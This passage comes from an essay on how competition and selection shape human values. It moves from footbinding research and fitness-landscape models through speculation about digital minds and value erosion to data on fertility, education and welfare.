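Later researchers' interviews with village women suggest a different explanation. Bossen and Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork that their families could sell. When factories made this work worthless, families had less reason to bind. The practice continued in many villages into the 1920s and 1930s, well after the main campaign. Bossen told CNN (2017) that some women born as late as the 1940s had bound feet for a short time.

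In *Economic correlates of footbinding*, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) analysed interviews with more than 7,000 women from rural China, 57% of whom had had bound feet at some time. Girls who made goods for sale were more likely to have bound feet. Girls who had heard that the government had banned footbinding were just as likely to have bound feet as girls who hadn't. The same researchers report that binding made no significant difference to most women's chances of marrying, or of marrying into a richer family.

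This evidence also has weaknesses. Parents decided whether to bind, and what their daughters had heard about a ban only indirectly indicates what the parents knew. Girls with bound feet also spun no more cotton per day than other girls, which is surprising if the purpose was to make them work. In *How moral progress happens*, the forum writer rosehadshar (2022) points out that estimates for Sichuan province differ widely. Bossen and Gates found that girls there who did handwork for sale were about 2.5 times as likely to have bound feet, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips put the figure at only 1.05.

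Taiwan provides a better test of whether the economy mattered. According to *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women there with bound feet fell from 68% to 11% between 1905 and 1920. Elliott Fan and colleagues found that more women unbound their feet in townships that grew sugar cane, which increased the demand for women's labour. To check that cane was the cause, they used the routes of railways that companies had built only to carry it. They also found support for the older idea that families bound feet to compete in the marriage market. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) likewise concludes that competition for husbands encouraged the custom and that the value of women's labour discouraged it.

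In Mackie's explanation, families were stuck with a custom that by then benefited almost no one, and coordination freed them. Bossen and Gates argue instead that the custom was profitable for many households, though terrible for girls, and that it ended because the economy changed. The finding that binding brought no advantage in marriage counts against Mackie, but the women studied grew up when the practice was already declining and natural feet may have become acceptable. Perhaps the convention held mainly in the cities and among the elite, while handwork mattered more in the villages. Most of the evidence fits Rosehadshar's conclusion that economic change made the end of footbinding nearly inevitable and the campaign made it come sooner.

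Female genital cutting, another practice that Mackie discusses, provides more direct evidence of a trap. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men favored abolishing it. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. The sample was small and unusually educated, but the result is what we would expect if people were following a norm they wanted everyone to give up.

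### Selection among equilibria

In the trading example, everyone using oaths is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using contracts, because nobody gains by switching alone. If every village uses oaths, selection won't change anything. But separate villages may settle at different equilibria. According to a tutorial by the Cultural Evolution Society, equilibria with higher fitness may then last longer, or other groups may adopt them.

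This kind of group selection is easier to sustain than the kind in the earlier sea wall example, where selection within each village worked against the norm. In a village where everyone uses contracts, a trader who goes back to oaths earns nothing, so selection within the village protects the good norm and selection between villages only has to spread it.

Suppose a village of 100 people uses oaths, and settlers arrive from a village that uses contracts. If there are 40 settlers, they make up 29% of the new population, below the threshold of one-third, and they end up adopting oaths. If there are more than 50, everyone ends up using contracts. Converting a village of 100 contract users to oaths would take more than 200 newcomers. Migration in both directions therefore favours contracts, the better norm.

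The opposite can happen if the worse norm is safer. Suppose that under the old norm people trade only with relatives and earn 1.5 whatever anyone else does. Contract users still earn 2 from one another and 0 from everyone else, so contracts now spread only if more than three-quarters of people use them. More than 300 settlers would be needed to convert a village of 100 to contracts, but just 34 newcomers could turn a village of 100 contract users back to trading with relatives. A worse norm can therefore replace a better one that needs widespread trust, even if everyone would prefer to live in the village that uses contracts.

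Selection can move a population to a better equilibrium only if several conditions hold:

- Some group has to reach the better equilibrium in the first place.
- Groups have to stay different despite migration. Conformity and punishment can help, as with the sea wall, and *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* adds copying people with prestige.
- The better norm has to make groups grow, survive, attract migrants or win imitators.
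- Enough people have to move or copy the norm at about the same time to get a new group past the threshold. One trader who comes home from a richer village and insists on contracts will just lose business.

Wright proposed a similar process for genes. In his shifting balance theory, chance carries a small local population across a valley, selection takes it up a higher peak, and its descendants then spread to other populations. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, explains that this should work best in a large population divided into many partly isolated groups. A better solution can't spread between completely isolated groups, and groups that mix too freely all end up alike. Biologists still disagree about how often evolution has worked this way.

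Even if all these conditions hold, the process selects for the success of groups. In the lending example, it would favour villages with debt bondage, which have a fitness of 9 and a moral worth of 2. We need some reason to think a group's success depends on treating people well before we can expect the process to improve values. Contracts that prevent disputes may meet that condition, but norms that help a group conquer its neighbours often won't.

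### Are there really isolated peaks?

A map of hills and valleys has only two horizontal dimensions, while a moral code may have hundreds of norms that could change. These extra dimensions may offer a way round a valley that looks impassable on the map. Suppose the lending village could also ask strangers to leave a deposit. This custom makes no difference on its own, so fitness stays at 5. But once it exists, lending becomes profitable and raises fitness to 7, and debt bondage can then raise it to 9. The village can therefore reach the higher peak without its fitness ever falling.

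Ridges may be common when there are many traits. Suppose only 5% of possible codes work reasonably well, and these are scattered at random. A code with 100 norms has 100 neighbours, so about five of them will work too, and each of those will have about five more. A society could move a very long way through this network without adopting a code that fails. If most landscapes are like this, the picture of isolated peaks is misleading.

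This weakens the argument that values get permanently stuck, but it doesn't imply that they improve. Selection doesn't push a society along a level ridge, so the society may drift at random for a long time without finding the way up. The ridge may also lead somewhere worse, as it does for the lending village. Extra dimensions don't help much if people punish every departure from the norm. According to *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, little is known about how rugged real landscapes are, even for microbes.

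Peaks also move when the environment changes. The geneticist R. A. Fisher thought that this would keep populations evolving without the process Wright described. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes an experiment with computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. In one environment, losing a particular logical function lowered the programs' fitness, so they rarely lost it and stayed below a higher peak. In another, losing it was usually an advantage, and programs that lost it went on to reach the higher peak. If the economic account of foot-binding is right, cheap factory cloth changed conditions in Chinese villages so that foot-binding was no longer a local peak, and families could give it up one at a time.

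However, a changing environment can move a society away from good values as easily as from bad ones. It also doesn't help a society escape a trap that works in almost any environment. For example, punishment could keep the fast in place in a poor farming town or a rich industrial one, as long as neighbours could still see who was eating.

Finally, there may be no fixed landscape. Wilson warns that when the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is, peaks can sink as populations occupy them, making the landscape more like a "wavescape". Competitiveness can also be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. Imagine that raiders defeat peaceful traders, but societies with strong walls and harsh discipline hold out until the raiders starve. Once the raiders are gone, traders outgrow the walled societies because they don't have to pay for guards. Raiding then becomes profitable again. Each society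 is fitter than the one it replaces, yet after three changes the region is back where it started.

In that case the three can't be ranked by fitness, and a civilisation would never settle on one of them. But it could still be confined to those three for a very long time. A fourth society that took better care of its weakest members would never become common if it lost to each of the other three.

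## Can competition drive out values that nearly everyone wants kept?

A society at a low peak has poor values because selection stopped too soon, but selection can also do harm when it works well. If competition keeps rewarding whatever makes people or groups more successful, it may gradually remove things that nearly everyone wants to keep, such as leisure, art and care for the weak. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on *Value erosion* uses the term for competition that locks in bad values because their holders outcompeted everyone else.

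Much of the argument concerns digital minds, because software could copy and redesign itself far faster than humans can. Competition took thousands of years to turn foragers into farmers, but it might change a population of digital minds in only a few years.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" are people who have become software. In this scenario, engineers learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Some of these minds make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate single abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and combine abilities from different people. A mind can rent a better arithmetic module than its own, then a better language module, and finally a module that makes its personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy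 it, but they are less efficient, so over time the outsourcers replace them.

The result might be an economy full of intelligent activity in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom considers this a disaster because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since a conscious mind running on silicon would matter just as much. This outcome might be avoided if the most efficient bundle of abilities turned out to be about the size of a human mind, perhaps because each module had to be tailored to the others. But human minds may be efficient only given the limits of human brains, which can't copy or exchange modules.

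In Bostrom's other scenario, "all work and no fun", minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, so people evolved to enjoy them. In a different economy, the most successful workers might be those who do only dull, repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Assadi suggests that digital workers might evolve to enjoy their jobs more or to be more afraid of doing them badly. Either change could raise output, though a joyful workforce would be far better than a frightened one.

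Bostrom argues only that past progress is weak evidence against these two scenarios, not that either will happen. Evolution did produce conscious, playful creatures on Earth, but we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it hadn't. If life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers on the rest would still look back on an unbroken record of success. Even if evolution was almost certain to produce creatures like us, the conditions that favoured our traits may not last.

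Digital minds could also bring back extreme scarcity. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days. Even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grew only with the square of time, much slower than repeated doubling. Unless something limited copying, the average mind's income would fall to roughly what it cost to keep running, with little left over for play.

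### Who gets outcompeted, and how

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake. They could lose to their rivals in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, as species do. Or they might keep everything they own but become an ever smaller part of the world, like a town of musicians who are never robbed or harmed while minds that care only about output fill the rest of the galaxy.

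Bostrom considers the musicians' fate a disaster too, because their rivals use resources that could have supported good lives. How bad it seems depends on whether someone's moral view is what Forethought calls easygoing or fussy. Eudaemonic agents could also become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If their share fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew fiftyfold, they would have five times as much as before. Bostrom accepts that unconscious robots could benefit everyone in this way.

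Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not preserve things like music and friendship, even if people who love them can spend money to keep them. First, more productive minds may become powerful enough to steal from the others or to change the laws in their own favour. Second, the eudaemonic agents' values may change, or their descendants may not share them. Third, the survival of good lives in the distant future is a public good. A million people might want it, but each knows that their contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

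### Would showing off preserve art and play?

People do many things that seem useless for survival, such as singing and joking. One evolutionary explanation is that these activities are evidence of hidden qualities, because they take so much energy or skill that they are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, and only someone with wit and spare energy can write a good comic poem. If future minds also needed to prove their abilities, they might keep singing and joking.

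Bostrom doubts that the need for extravagant displays will preserve what people value. Many natural displays evolved to attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. Future minds might also have ways to prove themselves that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits and watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most displays unnecessary. Finally, many extravagant displays aren't worth preserving. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Future displays might be beautiful, but they might also be ugly.

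The possibility of auditing is probably the most serious problem for the hopeful view. Some abilities are hard to judge except by their results, so the best way to assess a composer may still be to listen to the music. But this would preserve only the music that employers needed to hear, and only until someone found a quicker test.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is a negative-sum race, in which competition leaves all the competitors worse off than some alternative they could agree on. The second is that good values may be at a disadvantage even without such a race.

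Suppose ten bakers in a town each earn 700 a week and close on Sundays. Each would give up 50 a week to keep the day free. A baker who opened alone on Sundays would take 100 a week from the others, and one who stayed closed while the others opened would lose 100. So each baker does better by opening, whatever the others do. Once they all open, they share the same customers as before, so each still earns 700 but has lost a day off worth 50.

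All ten would sign an agreement to close on Sundays, provided they could enforce it. Arms races have the same structure, since two countries that both build more missiles may end up no safer and much poorer. In a race to settle space, each side might use up most of the resources it reached trying to stay ahead. Everyone has a reason to want agreements like these, but they can be very hard to make, so better ways to verify promises would help.

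Now suppose a chain of bakeries comes to town, and its owner doesn't care about days off and wants only to open more shops. Closing on Sundays would reduce the chain's income and give the owner nothing he values. The other bakers could pay him to close, but he would spend the money on more shops. Unlike before, not everyone wants the competition to stop, and the bakers lose ground because they value days off and the chain's owner doesn't.

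### The strategy-stealing assumption

Good values would have no such disadvantage if their holders could copy whatever their rivals did. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, names this idea after an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player in such a game had a strategy that guaranteed victory, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

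Applied to the future, the assumption is that any plan that gains influence for people with bad values would work about as well for a similar-sized group with good ones. The standard example is a competition between a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and a civilisation that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people. Both need energy, factories, defences and scientific knowledge, so both can follow the same plan for a million years and differ only in what they finally build. If the civilisation starts with 90% of the resources, it should end up with roughly 90% of the galaxy.

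The two could also bargain. Each wants matter left to use later, so neither wants to burn whole solar systems to arrive somewhere slightly sooner. They could agree on a border and both expand more slowly.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, because good values can restrict how their holders compete. Decent people may refuse to lie or break treaties. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, while their rivals have only machines. They won't want to create a miserable workforce, even if it would be the most effective one. They may also stop to think about what is right while less reflective rivals take the best territory. Some bad values come with taboos too, so not every opponent gains from this. But if many different competitors arise, those with the fewest restrictions are likely to do best.

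The hardest opponent would value only using up resources and spreading as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would make it possible to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would rather keep the galaxy for paperclips, but the growth-only rival would burn it. That rival would have no reason to accept an agreement to slow down, or to follow the example of others who held back.

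Whether bargaining can work depends on what the rival values. A rival that wants to end up with as much territory as possible might accept a border to avoid a ruinous war. Bargaining fails completely only if the rival values the speed and the burning for their own sake, and such a rival is partly the result of assuming the worst case.

There are some reasons to expect opponents like it, though. One is Hanson's prediction in *On Evolved Values*, which he later partly retracted, that our descendants will value having more descendants. He meant this to cover artificial creatures as well as biological ones. Rules might not stop such a value from spreading. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning the government's approval.

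Means can also turn into ends. The founders of a company might want profits to pay for a hospital, but their successors, promoted for raising profits, might forget about the hospital. A value system in which only growth matters could emerge gradually this way, without anyone choosing it.

### Will useful values survive because they are useful?

Competition created humans, including their capacity for love and curiosity, so perhaps it will keep producing similar traits. The main objection is that optimising hard for one thing separates it from others that used to accompany it. For example, students who understand history usually do well in history exams, but a school that pursues only marks may find that drilling model answers works better than teaching history. High marks would then be weaker evidence that students understand the subject.

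Whether competition preserves something good depends largely on whether an easier substitute exists. If students could pass exams only by understanding the material, pressure to raise marks would produce more understanding.

Competition might not drive out consciousness, because there may be no substitute for it. Perhaps any mind that can keep track of itself and its surroundings, and reflect on its own thoughts, is conscious. If so, even a ruthless economy would be full of conscious beings, and Bostrom's uninhabited society could exist only if no part of it had such a mind. But nobody knows whether this is true. Even if it is, those beings might not be happy, because fear might motivate them as effectively as joy.

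There is more evidence that competition favors cooperation. Groups that work together often defeat those that don't, and cooperation has evolved many times. Rules such as "don't steal" also save people from calculating whether each theft would benefit them. Liberal societies, which let people with different beliefs trade and work together, outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Future minds might develop similar norms for the same reasons.

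But cooperation may survive without friendship or kindness. Minds that could inspect one another's thoughts would have less need for trust, and minds that could calculate with little effort might decide each time whether to keep a promise. They could cooperate for centuries and still betray each other as soon as they would gain from it. A friend, by contrast, cares about you for your own sake. Cooperation also tends to benefit those who have something to offer. Humans have cooperated with one another on an enormous scale while treating many other animals terribly.

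Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, companies that kept employing people would lose to those that didn't. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain rich while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

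If this is right, the success of liberal societies is only limited reassurance, because it comes from a few centuries in which rulers needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Liberal norms might be just as successful among digital minds, but they might protect only the minds that others need.

Curiosity seems useful in almost any competition, since discovering new energy sources or weapons gives an advantage. But a mind could work out that research was worthwhile and do it without curiosity, just as someone can study tax law only to save money. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to find ways to compress the information it receives. Science seems a good way to do this, because a short law can summarise a vast number of observations. But the machine could do much better, without learning anything about the world, by building devices that sent it long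 streams of encrypted zeros and then revealed the key. Data that had looked random would then shrink to almost nothing.

Consciousness might survive severe competition, and some kind of cooperation and investigation probably would. There is much less reason to expect that affection, enjoyment or concern for the weak would be useful enough to survive.

### Variety and inherited legacies

Competition doesn't always make everything the same. Plankton compete for light and nutrients in water that is similar over huge distances, yet there are thousands of species. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, predators and parasites do well by specialising in it, which gives rarer species a chance. A very large economy might similarly have room for minds with many different habits and values.

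Past choices can also survive competition. Assadi cites some political constitutions and many features of the world's religions, which have lasted though they don't seem to be the most competitive options. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions may make their economies less competitive. Human bodies still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. If competition can settle into many stable patterns, the one it reaches will depend partly on where it began.

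People with good values could also find powerful allies. Bostrom points out that a war over resources would probably not pit all eudaemonic agents against everyone else. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance, and they would be safe afterwards if its members could permanently commit to one another. This makes their extinction less likely, though the war could still be terribly destructive.

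These arguments make a uniform future seem less likely, but a varied future could still be bad. Nature is extremely varied and also full of starvation and disease. An economy could contain a million kinds of mind and none that most people today would want to be.

Legacies last longest when they are only a small disadvantage in competition or when too many other things depend on them. Assadi warns that the present may be a misleading guide to how long the more disadvantageous ones survive. People are now rich enough to afford inefficient customs, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the practices best suited to it. Incomes can't keep growing forever if resources are limited, and technological progress may eventually stop. Selection could then remove disadvantageous legacies much as it removed the legs of whales' ancestors.

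### Can values and competitive behaviour come apart?

A more ambitious reply is that good values don't have to be useful, because their holders can do whatever competition requires now and pursue what they love later. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that selection shaped our ancestors' values because they couldn't do this. Animals don't plan for the distant future, so only those with an immediate desire for food or sex left many descendants. Parents also can't choose their children's values. If future minds could plan far ahead and create successors who shared their goals, selection would favour selfish goals over generous ones much less strongly.

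Christiano thinks selection would then favour patience because people who care about the distant future tend to gain influence over it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest. Christiano expects most such people to have fairly decent values. He guesses that a future based on humanity's combined long-term preferences might be ten times worse than the one he would choose, but probably not a thousand times worse.

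Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this argument using the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. A group's share grows only while the group spreads faster than average. Suppose patient altruists begin as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is impatient and spreads at a rate of 1. After ten units of time, the altruists make up about 60% of the population, and eventually nearly all of it.

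But fanatics can be patient too. Crawford adds a group of them that begins as 0.2% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.8. They overtake the altruists after a little over five units of time. The altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then declines, even though altruists still spread much faster than impatient people.

The rates are invented, and Crawford doesn't think any group would keep the same advantage forever. Altruists may reason better and compromise more easily, while fanatics may recruit well in a crisis and be more willing to seize power by force. The model shows that favouring patience isn't enough to make the future good, because it also matters which patient people spread fastest.

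Space settlement may be the competition in which a civilisation can most easily keep its values while behaving like its rivals. Suppose a humane civilisation races a growth-only rival to distant galaxies. Its probes would already carry enormous amounts of data, so adding an instruction to create good lives once there is nowhere left to settle might slow them by only one part in a trillion. After the rival had travelled 10 billion light years, the humane probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe puts most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before that gap mattered.

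The humane civilisation would have to use up resources at the frontier as quickly as its rival, but it could stop doing so in a region once the frontier had moved too far beyond it for the region to affect the race. The plan requires extraordinary self-control over billions of years, and it requires settled galaxies to be fairly easy to defend. If they aren't, the civilisation might have to keep building weapons for as long as the rival existed.

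Preserving values could put a civilisation at a greater competitive disadvantage than simply having them. Software can check for copying errors, so exact copies of a mind should be reliable. But a civilisation also has to improve its minds to remain competitive, and minds with a new design might not share the old ones' values. A civilisation that insists on preserving its values must test each design carefully, while a rival willing to let any successor inherit its power can skip the tests.

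Suppose two civilisations start with equal resources. One is careful, and its testing makes it grow slightly less than the other in each round of redesign. The table shows the careful civilisation's share of their combined resources.

| Growth lost in each round | Share after 100 rounds | Share after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 47.5% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 1% | 26.8% | 0.004% |

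A loss of 0.01% per round hardly matters even after 1,000 rounds, while a loss of 1% per round is ruinous. Nobody knows how much would be lost to testing or how many rounds there would be. If technology reached its limits, there would be nothing left to redesign, and a civilisation that had kept its values until then could go on copying them using few resources. The end of technological progress could therefore protect good values that are only a slight competitive disadvantage, even though it would give selection more time to remove those that are a large one.

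## Do education and welfare reduce selection pressure on values?

Education and welfare can make survival depend less on people's values, but this doesn't mean that selection on values has almost stopped, because values may still affect how many successors people leave. In a village without a doctor or a grain store, a family that thought it shameful to ask for help might starve in a bad year, while a family that took in every cousin might have someone to feed it. In a country with good schools, pensions, hospitals and income support, both families will probably survive.

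The claim about survival is largely right, but the claim about successors isn't, because people with different values still have different numbers of children and persuade different numbers of people.

### How institutions change who leaves successors

Far fewer people now die before they can have children. Life expectancy at birth was 37 to 40 years in pre-industrial Sweden and England, and by 2015 it averaged 80.7 years in high-income countries, according to Corbett et al. (2018). Much of the protection works whatever people believe. Clean water protects a child even if the parents think disease is a punishment from God. Welfare states are only part of the explanation, because better farming and transport began to break the link between grain prices and deaths in the eighteenth century, long before state pensions.

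Pensions and sick pay also make people less dependent on relatives. A woman who married outside her parents' religion might once have lost their help with her children, making the children more likely to die. This help matters less when few children die anyway. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* reports that grandmothers in Finland made less difference to their grandchildren's survival as mortality fell.

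Governments also support children regardless of what their parents believe. Bostrom notes that welfare programmes would keep alive any number of children that a couple could not support. If a couple think that God will provide for as many children as they have, nearly all of their children would grow up today, whereas half might have died in 1700. Welfare removes a penalty on having a very large family, so it can strengthen selection for values that encourage large families. Governments can afford this only because humans reproduce slowly. Bostrom points out that a programme guaranteeing an income to digital minds free to copy themselves would soon go bankrupt.

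Schools give children values from outside the family, but they don't protect anyone from selection. If we count successors by birth, their influence is a change in transmission in the Price equation. For example, if a mother's six children all adopt their teacher's values, she has passed on none of her own.

### The opportunity for selection

Biologists have a standard way to measure how much room there is for selection in a population. The geneticist James Crow proposed dividing the variance in people's number of children by the square of the average:

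I = variance / mean²

This is the "opportunity for selection". If everyone had the same number of children, it would be 0 and there could be no selection.

Suppose ten girls are born in a village in 1750. Four die in childhood and the other six have five children each. The ten average 3 children each, with a variance of 6, so the index is 6/9, or 0.67. All of this comes from early deaths, because the survivors all have the same number of children. Two centuries later, another ten girls are born there and, because of modern medicine, all of them grow up. Two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have four. The average is now 1.8 and the variance is 1.76, so the index is 0.54. It has fallen by less than a fifth, and all of it now comes from differences in fertility.

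Real populations have changed in a broadly similar way. Corbett et al. report that the index fell in most populations as they modernised, mainly because fewer children died, but that it stayed well above zero. Hed (1987), in *Trends in Opportunity for Natural Selection in the Swedish Population*, found a general decline in Sweden between 1750 and 1980, while differences in family size among mothers came to account for a larger share of the total. In Utah, however, the total rose during the nineteenth century because growing differences in fertility outweighed the fall in deaths among girls and women.

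But differences in fertility can grow and then shrink. In Finland, the average family had 5.4 children in the 1870s, 3.5 in the 1900s and 2.2 in the 1970s. The variance in family size divided by the square of the average was about 0.32, then 0.55, then 0.27. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* offers a likely explanation. Birth control made family sizes more unequal while only some couples used it, and more equal once nearly everyone did.

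The index also has two serious limitations. One is that it includes luck. In 1950 a 26-year-old Japanese woman had about a one in four chance of having a baby that year. Two women with identical genes, values and circumstances could therefore end up with very different families. van Daalen and Caswell (2017), in *Lifetime reproductive output*, calculated what the index would be if everyone in a population faced the same chances of birth and death at each age:

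| Country | Earlier index from luck alone | Later index from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.62 (1891) | 0.46 (2010) |
| Netherlands | 0.33 (1950) | 0.51 (2009) |
| Japan | 0.50 (1947) | 0.69 (2009) |

The index can rise this way because chance matters more when people have few children. Selection can't act on variation due to chance, since it doesn't come from differences between people.

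The other limitation is that children may not inherit whatever caused the difference. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genes explain only about 15% of the variation in fertility. The corresponding figure for values depends on how often children keep their parents' values, and could be much higher or lower. The index therefore sets an upper limit on how fast selection could act, but we can't use it to determine which values selection favours, if any.

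In 1974 a clinic offering health care and contraception opened in a group of villages in the Gambia. A study found that shorter and heavier women had left more children before it opened, and that taller and thinner women did afterwards. IZW (2013), the German research institute that publicised the study, attributes this partly to selection acting less through deaths and more through fertility. Height isn't a value, but the example shows that a welfare institution can reverse the direction of selection without stopping it.

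Greater freedom can even give inherited differences more influence. Researchers found no genetic contribution to differences in early fertility among Danish twins born between 1945 and 1952, but among those born between 1961 and 1968, genes explained 47% of the variation in what determined early fertility. The researchers attributed this to better living conditions, which had let people act more on their own inclinations. If the same is true of values, people who most want children may differ more from everyone else in family size when poverty and custom no longer determine it.

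### Evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom argues that modern humans are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning our inherited dispositions aren't adapted to the conditions that now determine how many descendants we have. People evolved a desire for sex and a tendency to love their children. Before reliable contraception, these were enough to produce large families, but today people can satisfy both with one child or none.

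Bostrom expects that selection would close this gap if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could change faster than genes, and beliefs that praised large families and forbade contraception might become dominant. On this view, low fertility is a temporary result of rapid change, and welfare does not make it permanent.

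Bostrom supports the point about culture with some figures that are now old and need checking:

- **Hutterites.** Women in this Anabaptist sect, which lives in communal farming colonies in North America, had nine children on average. The figure comes from research published in 1953, and Hutterite families have since shrunk by roughly half.
- **Catholics.** Catholic women had about 20% more children than women of other religions. This comes from a 2001 twin study and is a poor guide to the present. Italy, Spain and Poland all have largely Catholic traditions and now have some of the lowest birth rates in the world.
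- **University graduates.** Women with university degrees had 35% fewer children than women with less than seven years of schooling. More recent data confirm that there is a gap, but its size varies greatly and it can be reversed for men.

The changes among Hutterites and Catholics weaken the argument that high-fertility cultures will inevitably take over. A religion can keep its members and its doctrines while its families get smaller. But the argument requires only that some group keep having large families.

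### Education and family size

Research on education and fertility often combines three things that can change independently: the genes that help people stay in school, the schooling they get, and the value they place on education. Genes pass only from parents to children, but people can also learn values from teachers and friends.

Hundreds of thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny association with how long people stay in school, and researchers can add these associations up into a score. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated this score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, or about 3% of the average number of children. For men, the difference was 0.054 children.

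Even among women who had only the compulsory ten years of schooling, those with higher scores had fewer children, so education doesn't explain all of this. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score may partly reflect a tendency to plan ahead. Most of the difference arose because people with higher scores had their first child later. When the researchers excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger, the link between the score and family size disappeared.

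Each extra year of actual schooling was associated with 0.045 fewer children for women, so ten extra years would predict about 0.45 fewer, or roughly 16% of the average. Men with more schooling did not have fewer children.

In Estonia, the difference between men and women is larger. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) uses population register data on people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had 0.4 more children on average than women with tertiary education, such as a university degree. For women born in 1959, the gap was nearly one child, or about a third of the average for women with primary education, which is close to Bostrom's 35%. But among men born since the 1950s, those with tertiary education had more children than those with primary education.

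| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland: genetic score one standard deviation higher | 0.084 fewer children | 0.054 fewer children |
| Iceland: one more year of schooling | 0.045 fewer children | No significant difference |
| Estonia: tertiary rather than primary education | 0.4 fewer children | More children, for those born since the 1950s |

The register sometimes doesn't list a child's father. If this happens most often for men with little education, it would exaggerate their disadvantage. Even so, the results suggest that a value like "stay in education as long as you can" could lead a family's daughters to have fewer children and its sons to have more.

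Estonia is also a useful test of whether welfare ends selection. For most of the period it was part of the Soviet Union, which provided secure jobs, cheap housing, free schools and free health care, yet fertility still differed by education. Some policies also created new incentives. Housing was scarce, and young couples were much more likely to get a flat if they were married with a child, which probably encouraged them to start families early.

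In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found a similar pattern among 409,629 Britons. Genetic scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The pattern was strongest among poorer people and younger parents, and reversed among older parents. One economic explanation is that higher pay makes children more affordable but also makes time away from work more costly, and either effect can be larger.

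Welfare programmes probably didn't create the link between genes for education and family size, though they may affect it by making it easier for people on low incomes to raise children. In an American study that Corbett et al. describe, the link showed no sign of changing between parents born in 1919 and those born in 1955. Most people born around 1919 had their children before the large welfare programmes of the 1960s.

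These genetic changes are slow compared with cultural ones. Kong and colleagues estimate that Iceland's average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. They calculate that the total effect could lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade if the genes the score misses behave the same way. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade in the mid-twentieth century, ten times as fast. Schooling also expanded while selection acted against the genes associated with it. Kong and colleagues add that selection could change direction in a different social environment.

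### How small-family norms spread

People who want small families leave fewer children to inherit that preference, yet it has become common. In all the models meant to explain this, people outside the family play a large role in teaching.

One of them is the kin influence hypothesis, which holds that relatives encourage one another to have children more than friends and colleagues do. As people move to cities and spend less time with relatives, they hear less of this encouragement. Newson, Postmes and colleagues tested the idea in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (2006) by asking 379 women to play an older woman advising a younger one on whether to have a baby. Some played her mother and others a friend. When the younger woman was in a good position to raise a child, the odds that a participant favoured pregnancy were about twice as high for "mothers" as for "friends". When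 she was about to be widowed, the odds were about a quarter as high.

This fits the idea that relatives care more about whether a child will do well. But the differences appeared in what participants said they personally believed. The advice they wrote did not differ significantly, which is a problem for a theory about what people tell one another. The role-play also can't show how real mothers behave.

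Newson and colleagues also built a model of how a small bias could accumulate. Let p be the share of people with a large-family norm and A the share of teaching that parents do. Parents who hold the small-family norm still teach the other one with probability b₁. Non-parents with the large-family norm teach the small-family one with probability b₂. After teaching, the share with the large-family norm is:

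p′ = p + (1 − p)Ab₁ − p(1 − A)b₂

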